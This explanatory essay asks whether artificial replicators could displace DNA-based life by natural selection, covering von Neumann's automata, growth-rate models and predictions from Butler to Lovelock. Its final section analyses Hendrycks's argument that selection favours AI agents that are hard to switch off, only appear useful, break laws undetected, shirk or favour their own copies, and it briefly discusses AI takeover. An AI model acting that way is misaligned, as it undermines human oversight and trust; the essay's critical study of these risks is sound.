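# Could artificial systems replace DNA-based life through natural selection?

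## What replacement by natural selection would mean

Every known cell stores its hereditary information in DNA. The artificial systems that might replace DNA-based life through natural selection range from computer programs that copy themselves to robots and factories that build more robots and factories. In *Self-Reproducing Machines*, Taylor and Dorin trace the first long discussions of machines that reproduce and evolve to the decade after Charles Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859. Samuel Butler, one of the writers who took up the theme, predicted in 1863 that machines would succeed humans. Taylor and Dorin report that software that reproduces and evolves already exists, while self-reproducing hardware is mostly still at the stage of concepts and prototypes. They expect significant progress on the hardware to take several decades.

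### The conditions for natural selection

Darwin wrote about plants and animals, but the logic of the argument fits much else. The biologist Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced it to three conditions:

1. Individuals in a population differ from one another (variation).
2. The differences affect how well they survive and reproduce (differences in fitness).
3. Parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations (inheritance).

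The population evolves while all three conditions hold. The last condition is slightly too strong, because it is enough for a trait to pass down. *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith, 2007) describes a population in which tall individuals have more offspring than short ones, and height passes from parent to child. The next generation will be taller on average even if height brings no advantage from then on. Heritable variation is the biologists' term for differences between individuals that pass to their copies or offspring.

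Lewontin's conditions for natural selection don't require DNA or carbon. He specified no mechanism of inheritance, only a correlation between parents and offspring, and remarked that a population would evolve whether the correlation came from genes or from culture. One of the examples in his paper involves no organisms. Sol Spiegelman and colleagues mixed the building blocks of RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, with an enzyme that copies RNA and a single RNA molecule as a template. Copying mistakes produced variants, and those that copied faster than the original filled the mixture. *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics* describes a system without molecules, in which programs write out copies of themselves. A program's accuracy at a classification task determines how many offspring it has, and a copying error that leaves an offspring unable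 to run counts as a death.

Natural selection does not require scarcity either. Lewontin noted that two strains of bacteria with more broth than they can eat are still under selection if one divides faster than the other. It also matters little whether humans do the selecting. Godfrey-Smith treats the distinction between natural and artificial selection as having no theoretical importance within biology. Software that spreads because customers keep paying for it therefore also meets the conditions, provided its successors inherit the traits customers liked.

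A replicator is anything that gets copied and whose features affect how often it is copied. The biologist Richard Dawkins, who introduced the word, defined it more loosely as "anything in the universe of which copies are made" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction*, 2001). Godfrey-Smith objects that evolution doesn't require faithful copies, only offspring that resemble their parents more than they resemble randomly chosen members of the parents' generation. On this view, machines that only roughly resembled their predecessors could still evolve.

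Fitness is the average number of offspring an individual leaves that can themselves reproduce. This number leaves out time, which matters when one competitor might reproduce in minutes and the other in decades. Godfrey-Smith imagines two types that both split into two, one every day and the other every two days. Each individual leaves two offspring, so the types are equally fit by this count, but the first takes over because it doubles daily while the second grows by a factor of only about 1.41 a day. *Why there are so many definitions of fitness in models* (Smith, Doulcier and colleagues, 2026) calculates lifetime offspring and growth rate separately. If individuals give birth at a rate of 0.2 per unit of time and die at a rate of 0.1, each leaves 0.2/0.1 = 2 offspring in an average lifetime, and the population grows at a rate of 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 per unit of time. Growth rate is the more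 useful measure for competition between machines and organisms.

### A machine that builds its own copy

Machine inheritance at first seems logically impossible. A machine that builds another must hold a complete description of the product as well as the means to build it, so it seems that machines can only build things simpler than themselves. Building an exact copy of itself appears even harder, because the machine's description of itself would have to include a description of that description, and so on without end.

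In a 1948 lecture, *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, the mathematician John von Neumann described how a machine could build a complete copy of itself. The machine sits in a reservoir where about a dozen kinds of simple part float in large numbers. It has three components: a constructor that builds whatever a coded description specifies, a copier that duplicates any description without interpreting it, and a controller that operates the other two. When the machine is given a description of all three components, the controller starts the constructor, which follows the description to build a new set from the floating parts. The controller then starts the copier, which duplicates the description. Finally, the controller puts the duplicate into the new machine, so that it has everything its parent had, and releases it.

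The description covers A, B and C but not itself, which avoids the regress. The constructor follows it as a set of instructions, and the copier duplicates it as a photocopier duplicates a page. In lectures published after his death as *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966), von Neumann gave a practical reason for working from a description. The parts of a finished machine connect in all directions and are hard to check off one by one, whereas a description can be a simple chain.

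This arrangement also makes evolution possible. Random damage to a working A, B or C will usually stop the machine from reproducing properly. But a random change in the description shows up in the offspring, and if the offspring still works, its copier will pass the change on. Changes to the instructions for A, B or C are mostly fatal, so von Neumann added a component, D, which could be any device that reproduction does not need. A mutation in the instructions for D changes what the descendants can do without affecting their ability to reproduce. He wanted the definition of self-reproduction to include inheritable mutation, partly to exclude growing crystals. He also thought that machines below some threshold of complexity, which he guessed lay in the millions of parts, could build only simpler machines, while those above it could build equally or more complicated ones.

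All this was a proof of principle. According to Taylor and Dorin's chapter *From Idea to Reality*, von Neumann worked out only one version in detail, a pattern on a grid that needed about 200,000 squares for a single machine and its description, and nobody ran even a simplified form of it on a computer until 1995.

Cells use DNA in the same two ways. Ribosomes build proteins from its sequence by way of RNA, and enzymes called polymerases copy the sequence for the daughter cell, whatever it codes for. *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* draws this parallel and adds that von Neumann's scheme came before the discovery of DNA's structure in 1953. Von Neumann himself pointed out the main limit of the parallel, which is that a natural gene probably holds only "general pointers, general cues", while the machine's description is complete.

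### Every replicator borrows from its surroundings

Taylor and Dorin argue that no system is truly self-reproducing, because copies always come from a suitable structure in a suitable environment. Von Neumann's machine works only because somebody has stocked its reservoir with parts. He left fuel and energy for later, and the basic design cannot repair itself. Spiegelman's RNA needed an enzyme that it could not make. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that a strand of DNA on a glass slide does nothing, and that it needs elaborate molecular machinery to be copied. People need food and oxygen that other organisms produce, and a self-copying program needs computers and electricity.

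It would be unfair to dismiss machine replicators merely because they depend on something else. The useful questions are what they depend on and who controls it. At present, they depend on things humans run, including mines, chip factories and power stations. If machines displaced those humans before machines could do the work, they would damage the environment they depend on. Engineers use the word "closure" for the share of parts, materials, energy and instructions that a self-copying system can supply for itself.

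### Selection, takeover and stepping aside

Machines could displace humanity without natural selection. This would happen if a single AI system acquired the aim of seizing power, made a plan and carried it out. Such a takeover could be a single, quick event, and it would not require a population, copying or inheritance. To judge how likely it is, one would study that system's aims and abilities. Replacement by selection requires no plan or desire for power. In Lewontin's example, the strain of bacteria that divides more slowly shrinks to a negligible share of the culture without any fighting. To judge how likely this kind of replacement is, one would study whether machines in a population vary, whether the variation is heritable, and how fast each kind multiplies. Shutting down one dangerous system would end an attempted takeover, but it would do little about a population in which the next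 variant is already spreading.

People might also choose to let machines replace them, perhaps because they had come to see machines as worthy successors. The result could look similar to replacement by natural selection, with machines where there used to be organisms, but the cause would be a decision that people could debate and, for a time, reverse.

Actual events could blur these distinctions. Selection among AI systems might favour ones that plan takeovers. A firm that hands another task to software because its competitors have done so is making a choice, but hardly one about the future of life. Small choices like this are compatible with selection, just as a farmer can choose which cows to breed without having a view on what cattle should be like in a thousand years. Selection explains a replacement when inherited features account for which kind spread and nobody had to choose the overall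 result.

### Who or what would lose

"Replacement" can also refer to outcomes of very different scale. Humans could lose control but survive, perhaps comfortably, while machines decided how land and energy were used. Or humans could die out while other DNA-based life continued, since bacteria, grasses and insects lived without people for most of their history. The end of all DNA-based life is a far larger claim, because machines would have to destroy or outcompete every organism, including the microbes in soil, sea and rock, and then manage without whatever those organisms had supplied.

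The end of DNA-based life would include human extinction, but humans could go extinct while other DNA-based life survived. An argument that machines could cause human extinction therefore doesn't by itself show that they could replace all DNA-based life. A machine that could outwit every government on Earth might still be unable to outgrow algae. Taylor and Dorin, for instance, warn of existential threats "to biological species, including our own", which is a serious warning, but about species rather than all life.

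### How a small advantage adds up

Suppose machines grow at rate m a year and organisms at rate b, where each rate is births minus deaths per individual. If there are M₀ machines and B₀ organisms at the start, then after t years there are M₀e^(mt) machines and B₀e^(bt) organisms. Divide one by the other and the ratio of machines to organisms is

(M₀/B₀) × e^((m−b)t)

Only the difference between the growth rates matters. Population geneticists call this difference the selection coefficient. In *On measuring selection in experimental evolution*, Chevin (2010) argues that it predicts the course of evolution, while the more common measure, the ratio of the growth rates, does not.

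Suppose machines start at one part in a million and grow 10% a year faster than organisms, so that m − b = 0.1. They reach parity when e^(0.1t) equals a million, which gives t = ln(1,000,000)/0.1, or about 138 years. After 92 years machines are still only about 1% of the total. They reach parity 46 years later, and after another 46 years organisms make up only 1%. The machines' share follows an S-shaped curve, which *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments* (Fink and Manhart, 2026) describes as the typical course of a fitter microbe in a mixed culture. Machines that started a thousand times rarer would need only 69 more years to reach parity, but cutting their advantage to 1% a year would increase the time from 138 years to about 1,380.

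The formula describes real populations well over short periods. *The Canadian VirusSeq Data Portal and Duotang* (Gill, Jia and colleagues, 2024) describes a COVID-19 variant with an advantage of 0.1 per day, which rises from 10% to 90% in 44 days. Applying the formula over a century or more requires several assumptions.

One assumption is that the advantage stays constant. Fink and Manhart stress that fitness is specific to an environment, including everything living in it. One mutant among Spiegelman's RNA molecules doubled every 2.0 minutes in the presence of a certain inhibitor, while the original took 4.1 minutes. At those rates, the mutant would go from one in a million to half the population in about 78 minutes. Without the inhibitor, both doubled every minute, so their ratio would have stayed the same.

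The shared resource is a bigger difficulty. The simple derivation assumes that populations grow exponentially and do not interact, a condition that *Spatial competition constrains resistance to targeted cancer therapy* states when applying it to cancer cells. But no population grows exponentially for long, and Smith and colleagues note that crowding regulates all biological populations. If crowding reduces both growth rates by the same amount, the ratio of machines to organisms keeps growing at the rate m − b, and organisms must decline once the total stops growing. Chevin shows that this requires the faster grower to have the higher ceiling on its numbers. If both have the same ceiling and crowding slows them in proportion, the faster grower's advantage shrinks to zero as they approach the ceiling, and the ratio stops changing. Faster growth while there is room therefore does not guarantee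 replacement when room runs out. Competitive exclusion, the principle that two populations limited by the same resource in the same way cannot both persist indefinitely, is relevant to which outcome to expect. If machines and organisms do not share a resource, machines could outnumber organisms a million to one without reducing the number of organisms.

The example also needs a common unit, such as a share of energy or land, because counting one bacterium against one data centre makes little sense. It ignores luck, which matters while a type is rare. The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane showed, in a classic result that Smith and colleagues review, that a single newcomer with 5% more offspring per generation than its rivals has only about a 10% chance of founding a lasting line. Finally, the example treats m as a property of the machines, but m depends on people as long as they decide how many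 machines to build.

The oldest view, which runs from Butler to present-day warnings about AI, is that machines will multiply and evolve faster than organisms and that humans will fail to prevent it. Critics reply that humans, like dog breeders, decide which systems get copied and can keep them tame. Others doubt that machines would have the advantage, because carbon chemistry already supports thought and life very well. Still others expect humans and machines to depend on each other or merge, so that neither replaces the other.

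## The prediction that machines will succeed organic life

Within a year of *On the Origin of Species*, the botanist Asa Gray, a friend of Darwin's, compared natural selection to the way people improve their boats. If boats could breed, Gray wrote, they would pass on their variations as cattle do. Taylor and Dorin, in the chapter *Babbage Meets Darwin*, think this may be the first published comparison of biological and technological evolution. Gray used it only as an illustration. Samuel Butler, a Cambridge graduate farming sheep in New Zealand, later concluded that machines would succeed humans as the dominant form of life.

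### Butler, the clover and the bee

Butler's letter *Darwin Among the Machines* appeared in The Press, a Christchurch newspaper, on 13 June 1863. It begins by observing that machinery had advanced quickly, from the lever to the *Great Eastern*, the largest steamship of the day, while plants and animals had hardly changed. Butler proposed treating machines as a new kingdom of life. He argued that usefulness to humans acted on machines as natural selection acted on animals and plants, and that watches might one day drive clocks extinct. He thought people were giving machines more and more power to regulate themselves, which would serve them as intellect had served humanity. "We are ourselves creating our own successors", Butler wrote. He predicted that humans would become the horses and dogs of the machines, kindly treated because the machines would still need them. He called for every machine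 to be destroyed, and wrote that if this was already impossible, human servitude had already begun.

Machines could not reproduce without people, and in 1863 Butler could hardly imagine how they ever would. He returned to the problem in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), whose narrator translates a treatise that had persuaded a remote nation to destroy its machinery. Its author fears the speed at which machines are turning into something else, not any existing machine. The chapter *The Machines* addresses several objections.

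Butler answered the objection that machines have no reproductive system by comparing them to red clover, which sets seed only if a bumblebee carries its pollen. Clover still reproduces, and Butler counted the bee as part of its reproductive system. He asked why humans could not be part of the machines' reproductive system in the same way.

Butler argued that an industry could reproduce as a whole even if none of its machines copied itself. He answered the objection that a thimble-making machine never makes another thimble-making machine by pointing out that butterflies lay eggs rather than butterflies, and that most ants never breed. He thought a steam engine was more like a city than a single animal, since specialised machines make each of its parts and a further process assembles them. Von Neumann's design, in which one machine builds its own duplicate, is therefore only one way to meet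 the requirement of reproduction. Taylor and Dorin find Butler's collective version in some later proposals for self-copying factories in space.

The remaining objection is that humans will stay in charge because any machine that fails to serve them dies out. Butler granted that machines cannot fight one another for survival but thought they "have got man to do their struggling for them". A person who refuses a better machine loses out to a rival who accepts it. Machines can therefore advance even if nobody wants them to advance in general, as long as each person wants a better one than their neighbour has.

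Clover depends on bees but still reproduces and evolves, so depending on another species does not rule out either. But the comparison also counts against Butler's conclusion, because clover that exterminated its bees would produce no more seed. As long as machines need people to reproduce, they might come to dominate people but could not do without them. The prediction of replacement therefore requires a later stage, at which machines reproduce without human help.

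It is hard to say how much of this Butler believed. In another letter of 1865 he described machines as additional human limbs, which natural selection had preserved along with the people who used them. Butler denied any wish to laugh at Darwin, but scholars still disagree about whether he meant to support or criticise him.

### Machines that need nobody

The economist Alfred Marshall supplied the missing stage in a talk to a Cambridge discussion club in about 1867. He imagined a machine that learned by association, because the bands linking its wheels tightened the more often the wheels turned together. The machine might also make others like itself, with slight differences caused by accidents of manufacture. Those best suited to their surroundings would find fuel most easily and run longest. Marshall's account therefore included variation, inheritance and differences in fitness, about a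 century before Lewontin listed them. The talk did not influence the debate because it was not published until 1994.

The novelist George Eliot presented the question as an argument between friends in *Shadows of the Coming Race*, a chapter of *Impressions of Theophrastus Such* (1879). Trost, the optimist, says that machines are extensions of the human body and need people to build, feed and read them: "When we cease, they cease." The narrator replies that machines have needed less and less attention as they improved. He says that one might eventually find its own materials, repair itself and reproduce by splitting or budding, even if nobody intended it. Natural selection would then "drive men altogether out of the field". By that time, people would already have become fewer and weaker because they had less and less to do.

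Eliot added a possibility that Butler had not stressed, that the successors might not be conscious. Selection acts on what a machine does, so a machine that could do everything a person does would not be handicapped by a lack of feeling. Her narrator imagines a planet full of speeches and discussions with nobody there to experience them. When Trost demands to know whose premises these are, the narrator concedes that "Nobody really holds them."

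In *The World, the Flesh & the Devil* (1929), the crystallographer J. D. Bernal described a future in which people replace their bodies piece by piece. An elderly person's brain would move into a rigid cylinder with an artificial blood supply, and its nerves would connect to instruments and motors. Later generations would link their brains electrically, then exchange worn-out brain cells for synthetic ones. What people had inherited from the original life on Earth would dwindle until it survived, if at all, as a curiosity. Bernal thought the change could be so gradual that nobody would notice it.

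The replacement Bernal described would happen mostly by choice. He expected intelligence to overtake natural selection as a way of changing bodies, and he wanted artificial life kept from evolving freely except in experiments. His book does describe selection among space colonies, in a passage that Taylor and Dorin quote in *Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity*. The colonies are hollow globes about ten miles across, each with twenty or thirty thousand inhabitants and able to build another globe. As the globes multiply, they become different from one another and compete for sunlight and asteroid material, until some are forced out of the solar system.

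Bernal also argued that the successors should contain no living tissue, because organic bodies need warmth, water, food and a great deal of oxygen, all of which are hard to supply in space. He thought the advantage of having no organic material would grow as life moved into the cold between the planets.

He gave the whole scheme, or something like it, "about an even chance of occurring".

### Wesley and the competition for energy

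The physicist James Paul Wesley went further and counted machines as already alive. In *The Application of Some Thermodynamic Principles to Estimate the Likelihood of Life* (1966), a report for NASA on where life might exist in the solar system, he defined life by how it uses energy rather than by its chemistry. A living object exchanges matter or energy with its surroundings, keeps its interior more orderly than those surroundings, and maintains that order by turning useful energy into waste heat. Refrigerators, cars and growing salt crystals all meet this definition. Wesley admitted that calling a refrigerator alive seems absurd, but argued that finding one on Mars would matter as much as finding grass.

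The definition has a practical purpose, because anything that runs on useful energy might compete with humans for it, whatever its chemistry. Wesley wrote that a simple, carbon-free life form could conceivably eliminate humanity if it took the available energy first. His later prediction was unqualified. Freitas (1979), in *Xenology*, a survey of ideas about extraterrestrial life, quotes him as saying that "Machines will make carbon-based life extinct." In the same passage, Wesley says that machines obey the same evolutionary laws as organisms, compete with carbon-based life, and have been growing in total mass, efficiency and rate of reproduction.

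Wesley's definition cannot support that conclusion because it leaves out heredity, which Wesley considered a trivial feature of life but which natural selection requires. Cars do have a kind of heredity because, as Wesley observed, factories store the information for making them. But people run the factories and decide how much fuel to use for driving, so growth in the number of cars reflects what people want at least as much as cars' ability to obtain resources.

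### Genetic takeover

Wesley thought crystals a likely ancestor of life, because they grow, impose order on their surroundings and start new crystals from seeds. The Glasgow chemist A. G. Cairns-Smith had a similar thought in the same year and spent decades developing it, most fully in *Genetic Takeover and the Mineral Origins of Life* (1982). Nucleic acids such as DNA and RNA seemed to Cairns-Smith far too elaborate to have been the first genes. They must have arisen inside some simpler evolving system, which they later displaced. He called such a replacement of one hereditary material by another that first grew up inside the older system a genetic takeover. His version runs as follows:

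1. Water dissolves minerals out of rock, and clay crystallises from the solution in thin layers. The layers contain irregularities, such as an aluminium atom where silicon would normally sit.
2. New layers repeat the irregularities of the layers beneath them. When a crystal breaks, the pieces act as seeds and carry the pattern to new crystals. This is inheritance, and copying mistakes provide variation.
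3. The pattern affects how the clay behaves, for example how sticky or porous it is. Clay that stays put in a stream, where fresh solution keeps arriving, grows and seeds more crystals than clay that washes away.
4. Some clays hold or help to form organic molecules that improve their own growth or survival. Selection preserves these clays, and the organic chemistry becomes more complicated.
5. One of the organic products is a chain molecule like RNA. The system keeps it for some humble reason, perhaps because it helps to hold the clay together, but it turns out that the chain can itself be a template for copies.
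6. The new genes vary and evolve too. They control organic chemistry much better than clay does, and in the end the system reproduces without any clay.

No step requires foresight. The new material spreads because it helps the system it is part of, and the older material becomes unnecessary only at the end. Cairns-Smith compared the clay to the scaffolding that holds up a stone arch during construction. Once the scaffolding is gone, it is hard to see how the builders balanced the stones.

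Von Neumann had excluded growing crystals from self-reproduction because they lack inheritable mutation, but Cairns-Smith said some crystals have it. The evidence so far favours von Neumann. In 2007 Bart Kahr and colleagues tested the idea on crystals of potassium hydrogen phthalate, which are easier to study than clay. They cut up "mother" crystals, grew "daughters" from the pieces and compared the defects. The daughters inherited their mothers' defects but added so many new ones that the pattern would soon have disappeared. Clay might pass on its defects more faithfully, but experimenters have yet to show a line of clay crystals evolving by selection.

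The evidence is better for clay as a catalyst than as a carrier of hereditary information. James Ferris and colleagues reported in 1996 that montmorillonite, a common clay, helps chemically activated building blocks of RNA join into chains dozens of units long. In 2003 Martin Hanczyc, Shelly Fujikawa and Jack Szostak found that the same clay speeds up the formation of tiny fatty sacs resembling cell membranes. Neither effect requires the clay to store hereditary information. Cairns-Smith's reason for looking beyond nucleic acids has also weakened, since in 2009 Matthew Powner, Béatrice Gerland and John Sutherland made two of RNA's four building blocks from much simpler molecules.

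### From clay to culture

The roboticist Hans Moravec borrowed the phrase "genetic takeover" for *Mind Children* (1988) and argued that a second takeover had begun, in which DNA would be replaced as clay was supposed to have been in the first. Human genes built brains that could learn from one another, and this produced culture, which is information passed between generations outside the genes. People kept it because it helped them survive. It then spread from nervous systems to libraries and computers, and machines did more and more of the work of maintaining it. Moravec thought that culture still depended completely on human beings, but that machines would eventually manage "their own maintenance, reproduction, and self-improvement" and the takeover would be complete.

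If the clay hypothesis is wrong, Moravec loses his precedent, but the mechanism in steps 4 to 6 doesn't depend on clay. It requires an older system that benefits from a newer one, a newer system that acquires its own means of copying, and a point at which the older system contributes nothing essential. Whether culture and machines meet these conditions is a separate question from whether the clay hypothesis is true.

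DNA's takeover from RNA is a better-supported precedent. Most researchers on the origin of life think that RNA carried hereditary information before DNA did. RNA still catalyzes the reaction that builds proteins in the ribosome, and cells make the building blocks of DNA by modifying those of RNA. But RNA's sequences could be copied directly into DNA, because the two use nearly the same chemical bases, and every cell still needs RNA. If machines followed this example, they would take over one human role and humans would keep several others.

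Even Cairns-Smith's account offers limited support for predicting the extinction of organic life. In it, clay lost its place in one line of descent but kept forming in streams and soils. By analogy, machines could take over human culture, and with it the direction of human affairs, without affecting bacteria or grass. The prediction that DNA-based life will end also requires assuming that machines would use up what those organisms live on.

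Drawing on computer science, the physicist Doyne Farmer and the lawyer Alletta Belin made a similar prediction in *Artificial Life: The Coming Evolution* (1991). They wrote that a new class of organisms would probably appear within fifty to a hundred years. Humans would design the first ones, which would then reproduce and evolve into something else. Farmer and Belin considered computer viruses an early and crude example. They expected change to be very fast because artificial organisms could pass on traits acquired during their lives, including everything they had learned. The naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck mistakenly believed that animals passed on acquired traits in this way.

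Taylor and Dorin list several such shortcuts in *The Next Evolution*. A machine could deliberately change the instructions for its offspring instead of waiting for a useful mutation to occur by chance. It could copy the state of its control system, including what it has learned, into a new body. It could also design a better successor outright. Taylor and Dorin caution that some researchers doubt the reliability of one form of Lamarckian copying, in which a machine inspects its own body to make the description it passes on.

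### The argument in four premises

These writers disagree about much, but most of them rely on the same few claims.

1. Heredity does not depend on any particular material. The test is whether software can copy itself with inherited variation.
2. Designed inheritance is faster than mutation and natural selection. Two questions bear on this: whether improvements in software pass to later copies, and whether machines can build machines without human industry, since a better design spreads only as fast as something can build it.
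3. Machines can live where organisms cannot. This depends on whether machines can make their own replacements far from human suppliers, and on how much energy they need to think and how well they capture sunlight.
4. Competition favours the faster kind. The test is whether machines and organisms would compete for the same resources.

Therefore, the argument concludes, machines will replace organic life.

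The first premise is the best supported, because Lewontin's conditions for natural selection don't require any particular material, and von Neumann showed how a machine could meet them. But the premise establishes only that machine evolution is possible, not who would control it.

Freitas tried to estimate how much faster directed change is than natural evolution. Breeders took about 300 years to produce a miniature horse resembling an ancestor from 30 million years ago, which suggests a factor of about 100,000. For machines that design other machines, Freitas estimated a factor of about ten million, because computer memory had grown about ten-billionfold in a century, while brain capacity took a billion years to grow by a similar amount. Both comparisons are loose. Shrinking a horse is far easier than evolving one, and the second comparison sets the combined memory of all the computers on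 Earth against the capacity of a single brain.

A bigger problem is that Butler and Freitas both measured how fast designs improve, but replacement depends on how fast populations grow. A manufacturer can release a better car every year while the number of cars stays the same. Improvement helps machines replace organisms only if it raises their growth rate above that of organisms and keeps it there.

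On the third premise, Wesley calculated that a solar-powered engine of fixed size would deliver the most work at a distance of 2.75 times the Sun's radius, roughly a thousand times what it could deliver at the Earth's distance. The temperature there would be about 2,500 kelvin, too close to the limit for solid equipment, so he suggested an orbit somewhere inside Mercury's. Machines in space would also have unbroken sunlight and a very cold place to dump waste heat. However, all the material would have to come from planets or asteroids, which would take a great deal of energy. Wesley noted that visitors who had settled near the Sun millions of years ago should by now be blocking a measurable part of its light, and that nobody had seen any sign of this.

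The third premise is in tension with the fourth, because the better machines do in places where nothing else can live, the less they need to displace organisms. A population of machines orbiting closer to the Sun than Mercury could outnumber all the organisms on Earth without affecting them, unless it grew large enough to shade them. To drive organic life extinct, machines would also have to do better in soil, sea and sunlight on Earth, where organisms have been adapting for billions of years. Even there, Chevin's calculations show that faster growth does not guarantee replacement once a shared resource runs short.

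Machines could also replace organic life without competing with it. Freitas retells Poul Anderson's story "Epilogue", in which a human war has killed all life on Earth but left behind rafts that mine metal from the sea and build copies of themselves. Radiation damages their instructions. Most of the altered rafts sink, but some stop returning to shore to be unloaded, and eventually one begins to take metal from other rafts. Hundreds of millions of years later, machines have filled the land and sea.

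Another assumption of the argument is that humans will not control which machines reproduce. Taylor and Dorin observe that Karel Čapek was the only one of the early writers to give this issue much attention. In his play *R.U.R.* (1920), robots run nearly all of the factory that makes them, but the formula for their living material stays in a safe. When the robots revolt, the formula is all the surviving humans have left to bargain with. Butler and Bernal thought people could probably keep control only by giving up technology altogether.

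### Fear, welcome and a cool planet

The same prediction has pleased some people and horrified others. Butler's treatise writer wanted the machines destroyed while they were still primitive, and Eliot's narrator dreaded a world with no one left to feel anything. Dan Hendrycks, who argued in 2023 that natural selection favours AIs over humans, shares their alarm. Moravec called the machines humanity's "progeny" and looked forward to what they would become. Farmer and Belin thought artificial life could be a terrible disaster or the most beautiful thing humans had ever made, and urged people to start shaping it early. Bernal was calm about the prospect but expected many people to find it repulsive, and thought humanity might split into two species, one mechanical and one content with nature.

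James Lovelock expected machines to surpass humans and the rest of life to carry on. He was the chemist who proposed the Gaia hypothesis, that organisms help keep the Earth fit for life. In *Novacene* (2019) he predicted electronic beings that would think about 10,000 times faster than people and regard them roughly as people regard plants. The Sun has been growing hotter for billions of years, and Lovelock believed that living things had kept the Earth's surface cool despite this. He thought overheating would endanger electronic life too, and put the limit for an ocean-covered planet at about 50°C. He concluded that the machines would want to preserve the organisms that keep the planet cool.

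Lovelock's argument gives machines a reason to keep the Earth cool, but not necessarily to preserve organic life. If they could shade the planet with mirrors in orbit, they would no longer need forests and plankton to cool it. Machines living in space, as Wesley imagined, would not need a cool Earth at all. Natural selection would also work against the protection of organic life, because a cool climate benefits every machine on the planet, including those that do nothing to maintain it. A variant that cleared a forest for solar panels would gain all the extra energy and bear only a small part of the warming. Lovelock's machines would have to agree to protect the forest and be able to stop any that broke the agreement.

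## The warning that AI may soon evolve outside human control

Butler argued that machines would advance because anyone who refused a better one would lose out to a rival who accepted it. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, makes much the same argument about AI in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). As companies and armies compete, the more effective AI systems spread, whether or not anyone wants them to. Hendrycks argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour, so the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish.

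### Competition between firms and armies

Hendrycks imagines companies handing tasks such as advertising to AI agents, programs that carry out work with little supervision. Staff check the work carefully at first, but after months or years without mistakes, companies drop the checks because they look like wasted money. Managers also stop describing each campaign and just tell the agent to design one based on what worked before. They may give it a bank account and the power to hire people. Companies and countries that delegate less to AI fall behind their competitors.

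This story meets all of Lewontin's conditions. Agents vary because users adapt them to different jobs and set different limits. One firm forbids its agent to break the law, while a less scrupulous one tells its agent only not to get caught breaking it. Agents inherit features because developers build new versions from old ones, reuse training data or imitate a successful rival. Hendrycks stresses that agents don't have to copy themselves for this to happen. Agents differ in fitness because people keep and copy those that perform well, and an agent that can break the law undetected has more options than one that can't. Several AI generations might pass in minutes, so millions could fit into a human lifetime.

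The paper's historical evidence concerns safety in general. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. In the 2010s, AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, and its reasoning was much harder to follow. Language models then acquired abilities that their developers had not expected, some of them dangerous. Developers accepted each loss of understanding because the new systems performed better. This is good evidence that competition can override a safety property everyone would like to keep. It is weaker evidence about selfishness, because a program can be opaque without promoting itself at anyone's expense.

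### Why selection might favour selfish traits

Hendrycks uses "selfishness" to mean behaviour that helps a system's own information to spread, often at the expense of others, whether or not the system has bad intentions. Male lions, for example, often kill cubs fathered by other males, which makes the mothers ready to mate sooner. A gene that made males treat all cubs kindly would not last long. The AI equivalents are traits that keep a system in use. An agent built into a company's daily work is awkward to switch off, so it will tend to outlast one that is easy to remove. An agent that only seems useful may spread as well as one that is useful, if users can't tell the difference. An agent that gathers money and influence can do more for its owner, so more people will want one.

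This definition is broad. Hendrycks says that an AI that takes over somebody's job is often behaving selfishly. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which Hendrycks wrote with Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside, also counts AIs that help people build more intelligent but less interpretable AIs. By this standard tractors were selfish, since they spread at the expense of farm workers. But Hendrycks also describes selfish AIs as having no motivation to cooperate with humans. That is a much stronger claim, because a technology can displace workers and still do what its users want, as tractors did for farmers.

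### Why helping humans might not last

Hendrycks considers whether the mechanisms that lead animals to help one another would also make AIs kind to people. One is reciprocity, which works while each side has something to offer. Hendrycks expects humans to have little to offer once AIs far surpass them, and compares this to how rarely people cooperate with ravens.

Another mechanism is kinship. A gene for helping relatives spreads if r > c/b, where r is the relatedness of helper and recipient, c is what the helper loses and b is what the recipient gains. (Hendrycks's paper reverses this inequality.) Full siblings have r = 1/2, so a gene for helping them spreads if the sibling gains more than twice what the helper loses. Since r is roughly zero between an AI and a human, kinship would not lead AIs to make sacrifices for humans. It would lead AIs to favour one another, because r is 1 between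 identical copies of an AI.

Competition between groups can also reward cooperation, but it would favor cooperation with humans only if groups that included them did better than groups of AIs alone. Finally, very intelligent AIs might work out that harming people is wrong. Hendrycks replies that this would protect people only if moral truths exist, reason can discover them, those truths are good for humans, and the AIs choose to act on them.

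Even if most AIs were altruistic towards humans, an AI that stopped making sacrifices for humans but still benefited from the trust the others had earned would spread faster than they did. This is why Hendrycks, drawing on the biologist John Maynard Smith, regards complete altruism as unstable.

Reciprocity deserves more weight than Hendrycks gives it while machines need people to reproduce, as Butler's clover needs bees. People choose which systems to run, so systems gain a large selective advantage by helping them.

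### Cowen's request for a model

The economist Tyler Cowen, in Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, objected that such an extreme conclusion needed a formal model of the kind common in evolutionary biology and economics. He wanted the model to reflect that people will copy and recommend AIs that please them, at least in the early days, and that few people look for ruthless assistants. He also wanted it to include contracts that reward AIs for results, like those employers use with staff. If an AI shirked altogether, people might stop investing in it, and selection would then work against shirking.

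The Price equation, which Hendrycks cites, helps to show where the two disagree. It gives the change in the average value of a trait z from one generation to the next:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

Here w is the number of successors a system leaves, and w̄ is its average. The covariance is positive if systems with more of the trait leave more successors. The expectation term covers differences between systems and their successors, including deliberate changes by developers. Suppose 10% of agents cheat, and each cheat leaves 1.2 successors while each honest agent leaves one. Selection alone raises the share of cheats to 0.12/1.02, or 11.8%. If developers also retrain one in five of the new cheats to be honest, the share falls to 9.4%. Hendrycks expects cheats to leave more successors and correction to be too weak to offset this. Cowen doubts that cheats would leave more successors, given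 what customers want.

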